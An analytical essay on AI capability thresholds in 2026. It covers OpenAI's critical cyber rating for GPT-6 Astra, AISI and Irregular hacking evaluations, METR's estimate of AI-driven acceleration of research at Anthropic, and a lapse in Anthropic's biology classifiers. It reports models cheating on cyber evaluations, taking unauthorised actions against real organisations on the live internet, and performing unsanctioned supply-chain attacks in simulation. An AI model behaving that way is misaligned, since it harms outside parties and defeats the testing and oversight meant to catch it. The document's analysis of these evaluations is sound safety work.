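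In less than 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws in the operating system, which was in a hardened configuration, and built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would already need some access to the machine to use this exploit. OpenAI's two accounts differ on how many flaws the exploit used. The announcement of 1 September describes a chain of several, while the system card describes only one.

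Astra seems to have met the part of the definition that requires acting without human intervention. The experts chose the targets and, in the browser trial, told Astra that its first success didn't count, but they didn't tell it how to do the remaining work. An attacker without expertise could have given the same feedback by trying the exploit on an ordinary browser and reporting that it failed.

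The source code probably helped a lot, and makers of many important systems keep theirs secret. But Astra is also very good at working without it. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out how programs function from their compiled form alone, Astra solved 99.2% of 262 challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. The challenges come from only 19 programs, and a whole operating system would be much harder to analyze, but secrecy seems more likely to slow Astra down than to stop it.

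### Irregular's tests and the meaning of "hardened"

OpenAI also gave Astra to Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. The most relevant of its tests is FrontierCyber, which uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
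| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The increase is large, and Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The difficulty labels are forecasts, and not very accurate ones, since Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. The Elite challenges do seem harder. Astra failed all seven, which would happen only about 3% of the time if it had a 39% chance of solving each, as on the Hard ones. But it would happen about a fifth of the time if the chance were 20%, so this result can't show that such targets are out of reach.

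OpenAI's finding that Astra broke a hardened browser and a hardened operating system seems hard to reconcile with Irregular's. Part of the explanation may be that the two companies use "hardened" differently. OpenAI applies the term broadly, including to the V8 test, which doesn't involve a complete browser. Irregular refers to "fully hardened" targets, but its report doesn't list them or their protections.

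OpenAI's browser test was harder than Irregular's because Astra had to get through the browser's content sandbox, which it did. Astra also exploited a common browser in Irregular's tests, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, so that exploit would not have been enough to compromise an ordinary user.

Effort could also explain the difference. OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours in total, with web access and many subagents. Irregular's tests allowed no access to the public internet, and its report gives no time limits. Irregular used 226 challenges, and it seems unlikely that each received nearly as much effort as OpenAI put into a single browser.

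The two findings are compatible, because a model that fails to break a system on one attempt may still be able to break it. The working exploits in OpenAI's trials are good evidence that Astra can defeat some hardened systems when it has enough time and computing power. Irregular's results suggest that such successes are far from routine.

### Do two targets make "many"?

OpenAI has described success on only two systems, a popular browser and an operating system. "Many hardened real-world critical systems" more naturally means many different systems, though one could argue that these two are enough because they run on a huge number of machines.

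OpenAI's case depends on the browser and the operating system being a fair sample of similar targets. If Astra could break only a fifth of such targets in a day or two, it would have had a 4% chance of breaking both, so two successes in two attempts would suggest that it can break many others. But if OpenAI had tried ten targets and described only the successes, a model that weak would have had a 62% chance of breaking at least two. OpenAI mentions "several" trials on software "including" the browser and the operating system, which leaves the total number unclear. It could settle much of this by publishing how many targets it tried, without naming any of them.

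Irregular's results help a little here. Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and databases, which adds breadth, but these targets were not fully hardened.

The phrase "all severity levels" is less of a problem. One flaw Astra found for Irregular let a phone app that could read text messages also change or delete them. Another, in a widely used database, let an attacker run commands on the server. These flaws cover a fair range of severity, and a model that can find serious flaws is worrying even if it misses minor ones.

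The term "critical systems" is vaguer. OpenAI wants to prevent disasters such as disruption of industrial control systems and an intrusion into international finance with losses in the billions. Banks and power companies depend on ordinary operating systems and browsers, so flaws in that software matter to them. But an attacker would usually also have to get through specialised equipment and software, which the two trials did not cover.

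For this first route to the Critical level, the claim of "many" is extrapolated from a small number of successes. The extrapolation is reasonable, and it errs on the side of caution because it leads to stronger safeguards. But "probably meets" would have described the evidence better than "meets".

### Attacking a whole network

The second route, a complete attack on hardened targets, requires an attacker not only to have an exploit but also to move between machines, find valuable accounts and recover from mistakes. When OpenAI made its decision, its main outside evidence on this came from CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's tests. Astra completed 9 of 10 long scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol.

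The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the same ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles on individual skills. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

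The model didn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. That is weak evidence about whether it can attack such equipment, because it got stuck earlier, in the office part of the network.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement than the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, which could easily be luck. Two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five.

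The two versions also caused some confusion. Epoch AI explains that the early version was about as good at cyber tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which led some people to think Anthropic had exaggerated. Anthropic's partners received the stronger version.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, under a token limit that AISI keeps low to compare models over time. The test is now close to saturated, and AISI can't say whether progress has sped up again or these two models are exceptions.

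The two ranges were seriously limited as tests of attacks on well-defended systems. AISI had planted weaknesses in them, they had no defenders or defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI then built Zero Energy, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network with a security-reviewed design and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

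GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the original Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

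Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were much below 80%. But all the runs used the same network, so they are better evidence of the model's reliability there than of how many other networks it could compromise. Thesis9 points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring ability but means the public couldn't expect the same result.

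Even so, Zero Energy is the best evidence that Astra meets the second part of the Critical definition, because nobody had prepared a route and the model had to devise its own. Whether the result is enough depends on whether a well-designed network still counts as a hardened target when nobody is defending it. Many organisations have no one watching their networks at night, so the test resembles some real conditions. But Astra might do much worse against a team that notices the intrusion after an hour and starts disconnecting machines. Irregular's results on evasion also suggest this. Astra succeeded in 52% of those tasks, almost the same as Sol's 51%, although it had improved at nearly everything else.

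AISI published this result three months after OpenAI's designation. OpenAI made its decision on thinner evidence, and the later evidence has mostly supported it.

### Why cyber ability is easier to test

Attacking a laboratory computer is much like attacking anyone else's, because the software is an exact copy. The result is clear, since the model's command either runs or doesn't, and testers can wipe the machine and repeat the test. They can also report the flaws to the software's maintainers, who must confirm and repair them. This provides an outside check on OpenAI's claims, though the public will see little of it until OpenAI can safely name the products.

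Biology offers almost no evidence of this kind, because nobody can make a weapon to see whether a model's advice works. Developers must use harmless substitutes, and OpenAI acknowledges that its bat coronavirus task, for example, is less relevant to the threat than the design problem it stands in for.

Biology experiments also require physical work. A model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but in most laboratories it has to work through a person, who may misunderstand its instructions or make a mistake in following them. This is partly why the large laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million. That amount would pay for the computing in about 38,000 runs of Zero Energy at $50 each, excluding the cost of building the range. AISI can test a new model within weeks, while the results of a biology trial are out of date before they are published.

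A model can pass a direct test by exploiting a mistake in it, without having the skill the test is meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For one of its benchmarks, OpenAI has a second model check that each successful exploit used the intended flaw.

Testing can also cause real harm. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. Unlike biology testers, who avoid the dangerous act altogether, cybersecurity testers perform it inside a container, and part of what they measure is the ability to escape that container.

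Testers can avoid this danger by having another model simulate the whole environment, so that no action has any real effect. AISI tested Astra this way before its release to see whether it would go beyond its instructions. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra did, and more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

OpenAI found the opposite in its own test, which tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried this 56% of the time and Astra never did. The scenarios were different, and training may have removed one kind of misconduct but not others. Either way, it is much harder to establish what a model would do than what it can do, even in the domain where tests are most direct.

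### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of its cyber abilities, yet its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for them.

Mythos Preview might well have met such a threshold. In April, Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, which is very close to what Astra did in OpenAI's trials some months later. Axios described Astra's designation as the first time any model had posed a critical cyber risk. It was the first time OpenAI had used the label, but OpenAI doesn't apply it to other companies' models. AISI expects to test models from other developers on Zero Energy, which would allow a fairer comparison.

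There are reasonable arguments for leaving cybersecurity out of Anthropic's thresholds. The company's policy deals with catastrophes, and its biological thresholds mark a point at which a model removes the main obstacle to one. Such a point is harder to find for cyberattacks, because the damage depends heavily on how quickly other people repair their software, and the ability that helps an attacker also helps with the repairs. OpenAI's attempt to define a threshold shows the difficulty, since it depends heavily on the undefined words "many" and "hardened".

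The policy also addresses cyber skill indirectly, as part of the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but warned that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so good at hacking. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before making it widely available to staff.

The main argument for a threshold is that it commits the company in advance. OpenAI's definition was vague, but it still obliged the company to act in August, when it had only preliminary results and a commercial reason to continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns. Anthropic was arguably more cautious in April, when it withheld Mythos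 Preview from the public altogether. But Anthropic did so by choice, and could have reversed the decision a week later without breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy.

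## Speeding up AI research itself

The ability to speed up AI research harms nobody directly, but it could leave everyone less time to prepare for later models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that models are two years of ordinary progress away from the expert threshold in biology, and that governments need 18 months to improve the screening of DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. Governments would finish six months early at the usual pace, but if progress were twice as fast, models would reach the threshold in one year, six months before governments were ready.

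The effect could be much larger than a doubling. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. (R&D is research and development.)

This ability is also harder for outsiders to examine than the others. They can test whether a model can break into a practice network, but testing a model doesn't show how fast a company is improving its models. The pace depends on the company's staff, computing power and unreleased systems, and the best evidence is in internal records that the company treats as trade secrets.

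### How Anthropic and OpenAI define the threshold

Anthropic's AI research threshold has two routes: models that could replace its research staff, and a doubling of the pace of progress. The current dispute concerns the second, which Anthropic calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two main conditions:

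- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic also considers whether progress looks set to accelerate further.

The first condition is demanding because its baseline is the fastest earlier period, which excludes slow years that would make any later increase look large. The second is fairly lenient because AI only has to be a plausible cause.

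In 2025, Anthropic's policy had two levels for AI research. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It reached the higher level if it could cause a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress in one year, measured against the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic reworded the threshold again in April 2026 and said that the substance had not significantly changed. The threshold still requires a doubling, but of the fastest earlier rate rather than an average, which is harder to reach.

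A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. The level doesn't require the company's overall progress to speed up by any particular amount.

### From "very low" risk to "may imminently meet"

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR agreed about the risk but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

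Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as before, though it calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates from this figure that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). That assumption is questionable, because a model can easily write more lines than a person would for the same job. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

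In August, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, found that the company was noticeably less confident in this view. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated.

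The public version of the report simply said "not yet", but the private version showed that Anthropic considered the question close. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

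In early November, Anthropic told potential investors in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies use these filings to warn of anything that might go wrong, because leaving out a real risk is more dangerous for them than including one that never materialises. The statement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had raised its estimate, but it gives a better idea than the public report did of how close the company thought it was to the threshold.

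### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study so far. It is based on work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

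METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and staff for evidence about them. Anthropic could decline METR's requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast AECI had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

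| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row makes the result look more precise than it is. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing the assumptions about difficulty produces the range in the second row, and METR thought most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

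METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In the first case, Anthropic's true acceleration would be smaller than 1.9.

The data could also reflect a single jump. Anthropic calculated that its best models had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, and that Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. If the pace had doubled, models would pull ahead of the old trend by 13.6 points a year and reach a 5.8-point lead in about five months. One large breakthrough followed by progress at the old rate could produce the same score at that point.

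More models help separate the two explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a single jump could explain the public models alone, but that the unreleased models make this hard to believe. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He notes that estimates of the acceleration rose from at least 1.5 times in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card and 1.9 in METR's assessment. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

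### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but much less certain about the 80% figure. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR also found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by themselves, though staff saw early signs that this might change. Anthropic is therefore probably further from its first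 route to the threshold, replacing the research staff, than from its second.

AI progress has accelerated before for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI studied four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A better training method can thus produce the same acceleration as automated research, and outsiders would need to see what happened inside the company developing the models to tell which was the cause.

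Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

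That is a reasonable concern, especially if faster AI progress is itself the danger. But it means the public has to trust METR on the point that matters most for the second condition. METR has earned some of that trust. It sharply criticised Anthropic's evidence in February, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Still, the METR team did not unanimously agree that progress had about doubled, and readers can't tell why its members disagreed.

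### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as Anthropic's August report, covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

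Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material, goes further, concluding from the published findings and Anthropic's policy that the company has already crossed the threshold. If progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, both of the conditions she lists seem to hold. The question of whether progress will keep accelerating doesn't help Anthropic much either. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

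Her conclusion may be right, but METR's baseline differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR used the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of METR's period. If its fastest sustained pace was 20% above METR's baseline, for example, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But AI was already helping somewhat by 2025, which could make METR's baseline too high and its estimate of the acceleration too low.

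Benchmark results also may not support a claim about "overall" progress, because benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks with gradable answers. METR limits its conclusion to such tasks. If models are improving more slowly at open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, overall progress may not have doubled.

In Cotra's summary, the policy requires only that overall progress doubles and that AI is a plausible cause, so AI's exact share of the speedup matters less than it might seem. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times. That would fail a test that required AI to double progress by itself, but the figure to compare with the policy's threshold is 1.9.

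The public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, though the evidence is stronger for October than for July. But Anthropic could not convincingly claim to be well below the threshold. The rule it applied to Claude Opus 4 in biology would require it to act as though it had crossed.

Admitting that a model has crossed the threshold could trigger Anthropic's commitment to delay development when it has a clear lead. If the company answers "not yet", it doesn't have to decide whether that commitment applies. The company therefore has a reason to prefer the lower estimate, though the estimate may still have been honest.

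### Why doubling progress takes more than twice the work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Her calculation starts from effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A company that doubles both its training computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms quadruples its effective compute.

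Because the two factors multiply, their exponential growth rates add. Let *s* be the share of ordinary progress that comes from better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress, so they must improve at

*1 + 1 ÷ s*

times their old rate for overall progress to double. If algorithms usually provide two thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. If they provide half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra gives the same range of about 2.5 to 3, and widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

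The next step concerns what it takes to find better algorithms. Researchers need time to think and write code, but they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs:

*rate of algorithmic progress ∝ L^a × E^(1 − a)*

Here *L* is research labour, *E* is the computing power available for experiments, and *a* is the weight of labour. If the two inputs matter equally, *a* is one half. AI then has to multiply labour by four to double algorithmic progress, and by nine to triple it.

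Multiplying labour by nine is roughly like letting each researcher do nine hours of work in every hour, including the reading, meetings and thinking. Having nine times the staff would achieve less, because large teams waste effort on coordination and many tasks can't be divided. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses this stricter meaning to question whether Anthropic's models had achieved even a fourfold gain.

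Cotra thinks the current figure may be around ten. As researchers use up the easier ideas, each improvement takes more work. Growth in staff and computing power made up for this at the old pace of progress, but faster progress uses up ideas sooner, and staff and computing power aren't growing any faster to match. AI must therefore help more and more just to hold progress at twice its old rate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's figure, but METR considers the polls very loose evidence.

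The result depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with experiments:

| Weight of labour (*a*) | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| One half (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| One third | 8 times | 27 times |

The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, adding labour would soon stop helping. AI could then speed up progress only by improving the experiments or reducing the computing power they need, and a large measured acceleration would be a reason to look again for other causes. Cotra also treats faster improvement on the benchmark index as equivalent to faster growth in effective compute. This could be wrong if companies have become better at training for the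 skills that benchmarks measure.

Running the calculation in reverse gives a rough check, assuming that labour and experiments matter equally, that algorithms provide half of ordinary progress, and that ideas don't get harder to find. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI had made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. If that applied to all research labour, overall progress would be only about 1.1 times as fast. With a fourfold gain, overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast, and with the 12-fold gain in the staff polls, it would be 2.2 times as fast.

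The polls and the benchmark trend therefore roughly agree, which modestly supports Cotra's model. But staff could easily overestimate their own gains, and a smaller gain would be consistent with some of the measured acceleration having come from hiring or better training methods.

Cotra's most alarming conclusion is that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion about recursive self-improvement. The acceleration could compound because a better model can help build the next one sooner. But the diminishing returns that raise Cotra's estimate of today's labour gain also make further acceleration harder. Which effect is stronger depends partly on the bottlenecks that METR studied at Anthropic, and the details of those bottlenecks are redacted.

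### OpenAI's first High model

In November, OpenAI reported that one of its models had crossed the company's own, lower threshold. It had not designated GPT-6 Astra High for self-improvement when it released that model in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the finding in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first such model that it is deploying "externally", so an internal model may have met the threshold earlier.

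If the mid-career assistant in OpenAI's definition is as productive as the researcher it helps, research labour doubles. Under the same assumptions as before, this finding would then mean that OpenAI's overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast, not twice as fast. The rate in OpenAI's Critical level is five times that of 2024, and Anthropic's doubling falls between the two.

A company with the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic would therefore probably be past OpenAI's High level but far short of the rate set for its Critical level. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with admitting that it had crossed the threshold. He notes that it strengthened its monitoring and alignment checks for the model, but doubts that these would be enough when they mattered most.

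### Thresholds for a rate of progress

A company can find out whether a model can write a working exploit by testing it once, but measuring a rate of progress takes several models over many months. At first, the company can't distinguish a lasting acceleration from one unusually good model. METR needed a year of data after October 2025 to reach an estimate that still ranges from about 1.3 to 3.

The delay matters most when the threshold has been crossed. METR's judgement about the models of 15 July came out on 5 November, almost four months later. If Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, the company would have made more than seven months' worth of progress at the normal rate in that time.

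This threshold concerns a company's rate of research progress, which depends on many models, people and machines, so it is also slightly misleading to say that a single model has crossed it. The models that contribute most may never go on sale. METR recorded when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, since it can start speeding up research then. Safeguards that a company applies only before public release would come too late to affect this internal use.

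Anthropic's policy partly avoids the problem by including progress that the company *expects* as well as progress it has observed. Using forecasts means the threshold can give a warning in time, but it also makes the announcement that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold harder to interpret. "May" could mean that the company thinks a doubling is possible next month, which doesn't necessarily amount to expecting it, or that it thinks a doubling is 70% likely, which probably does.

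Anthropic could remove much of this ambiguity by stating in advance how likely a doubling must be to count as expected, and publishing its estimate of that likelihood in each risk report. It already forecasts how future models will perform, and Mowshowitz quotes METR confirming that Anthropic shared some of those forecasts during the assessment. A single probability would reveal much less to competitors than the data behind it.

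## From capability to actual risk

A model that has crossed a threshold can pose little risk, and a model well below it can do a lot of damage. A rough estimate of the risk from misuse shows why:

*extra attacks per year = N × s × u × q*

where

- *N* is the number of people a year who would try to use the model for an attack
- *s* is the share of them who get past the safeguards
- *u* is the uplift, counted here as the rise in a person's chance of managing the part the model helps with
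- *q* is how often the remaining steps then succeed, such as getting materials and avoiding the police.

Capability thresholds are almost entirely about *u*. The invented numbers below show how risk can fall while capability rises.

| | Older model, weak safeguards | New model, strong safeguards | New model while its safeguards are down |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try (*N*) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
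| Share who get past the safeguards (*s*) | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Added chance of success (*u*) | 2 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Success in the remaining steps (*q*) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extra attacks per year | 0.1 | 0.04 | 1 |

The new model helps attackers ten times as much as the old one, but the risk is 60% lower because so few of them get past the safeguards. While the safeguards are down, the risk is 25 times as high as when they work, and ten times as high as with the old model. A lapse of about 23 days in a year would cancel the reduction in risk. As models become more capable, their safety depends more on keeping *s* low at all times.

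The factors also affect each other. News that a model can help might tempt more people to try, so *N* could rise along with *u*. But the people best at getting past safeguards may need the model's help least, in which case the formula would overstate the risk.

### How many people would try

Anthropic made a calculation of this kind for novel weapons in its August 2026 Risk Report. It estimated a 1% to 10% chance that any one well-resourced actor tries to make such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or lets it escape (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

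Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Mowshowitz quotes totals of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such actors. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom.

The upper end is about a 0.2% chance per year of a disaster that Anthropic thinks could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. At that scale, the expected loss would be at least twice that from a 1% chance of another COVID-19, and Anthropic says even that smaller expected loss could be hundreds of billions of dollars.

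Mowshowitz thinks the estimates are too low. He finds 1% to 10% hard to reconcile with history if the actors include large states. He also argues that an actor who expected to succeed would be much more likely to try. If so, a model that doubled the chance of success could more than double the risk, because more actors would try.

We have little evidence about how many people try. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some in biology. WDBO (2026) reports that unnamed actors tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, and that one request concerned making a virus more harmful. *N* is therefore not zero, but Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so nobody can tell from them whether the total is five or 500.

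### Eleven months without biology classifiers

The same Risk Report disclosed a lapse in safeguards. Anthropic pays outside contractors to chat with its models and rate their answers, and it uses the results in training. From May 2025, when it first deployed the ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) puts the total at about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people.

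A software flag meant for internal use caused the problem. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have caught, so the monitoring that should have revealed the problem could not detect it.

Anthropic had left vendors to vet the contractors they employed. It admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the novices described in the first biology threshold, and that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one.

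After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the safety tests. They found a handful of conversations containing information that could be used for good or harm, but no clearly concerning misuse.

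That is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap to build a weapon. Anthropic also notes that most of the conversations were short, and it thinks serious help takes repeated use over weeks. That argument is less reassuring, because the average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges over the period. A patient person could have spread a project over many short conversations, each of which might have looked harmless to Sonnet 5.

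In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic now thinks it should have said "low". The models' abilities in February were the same under both ratings, but Anthropic's estimate of *s* was wrong because it had overlooked a way around the safeguards.

The correction is modest, which is reasonable because the gap was open only to contractors and the review found no attack. In the invented example, any would-be attacker could exploit the lapse. In this case, an attacker would have had to get hired first and to know or discover that the classifiers were off.

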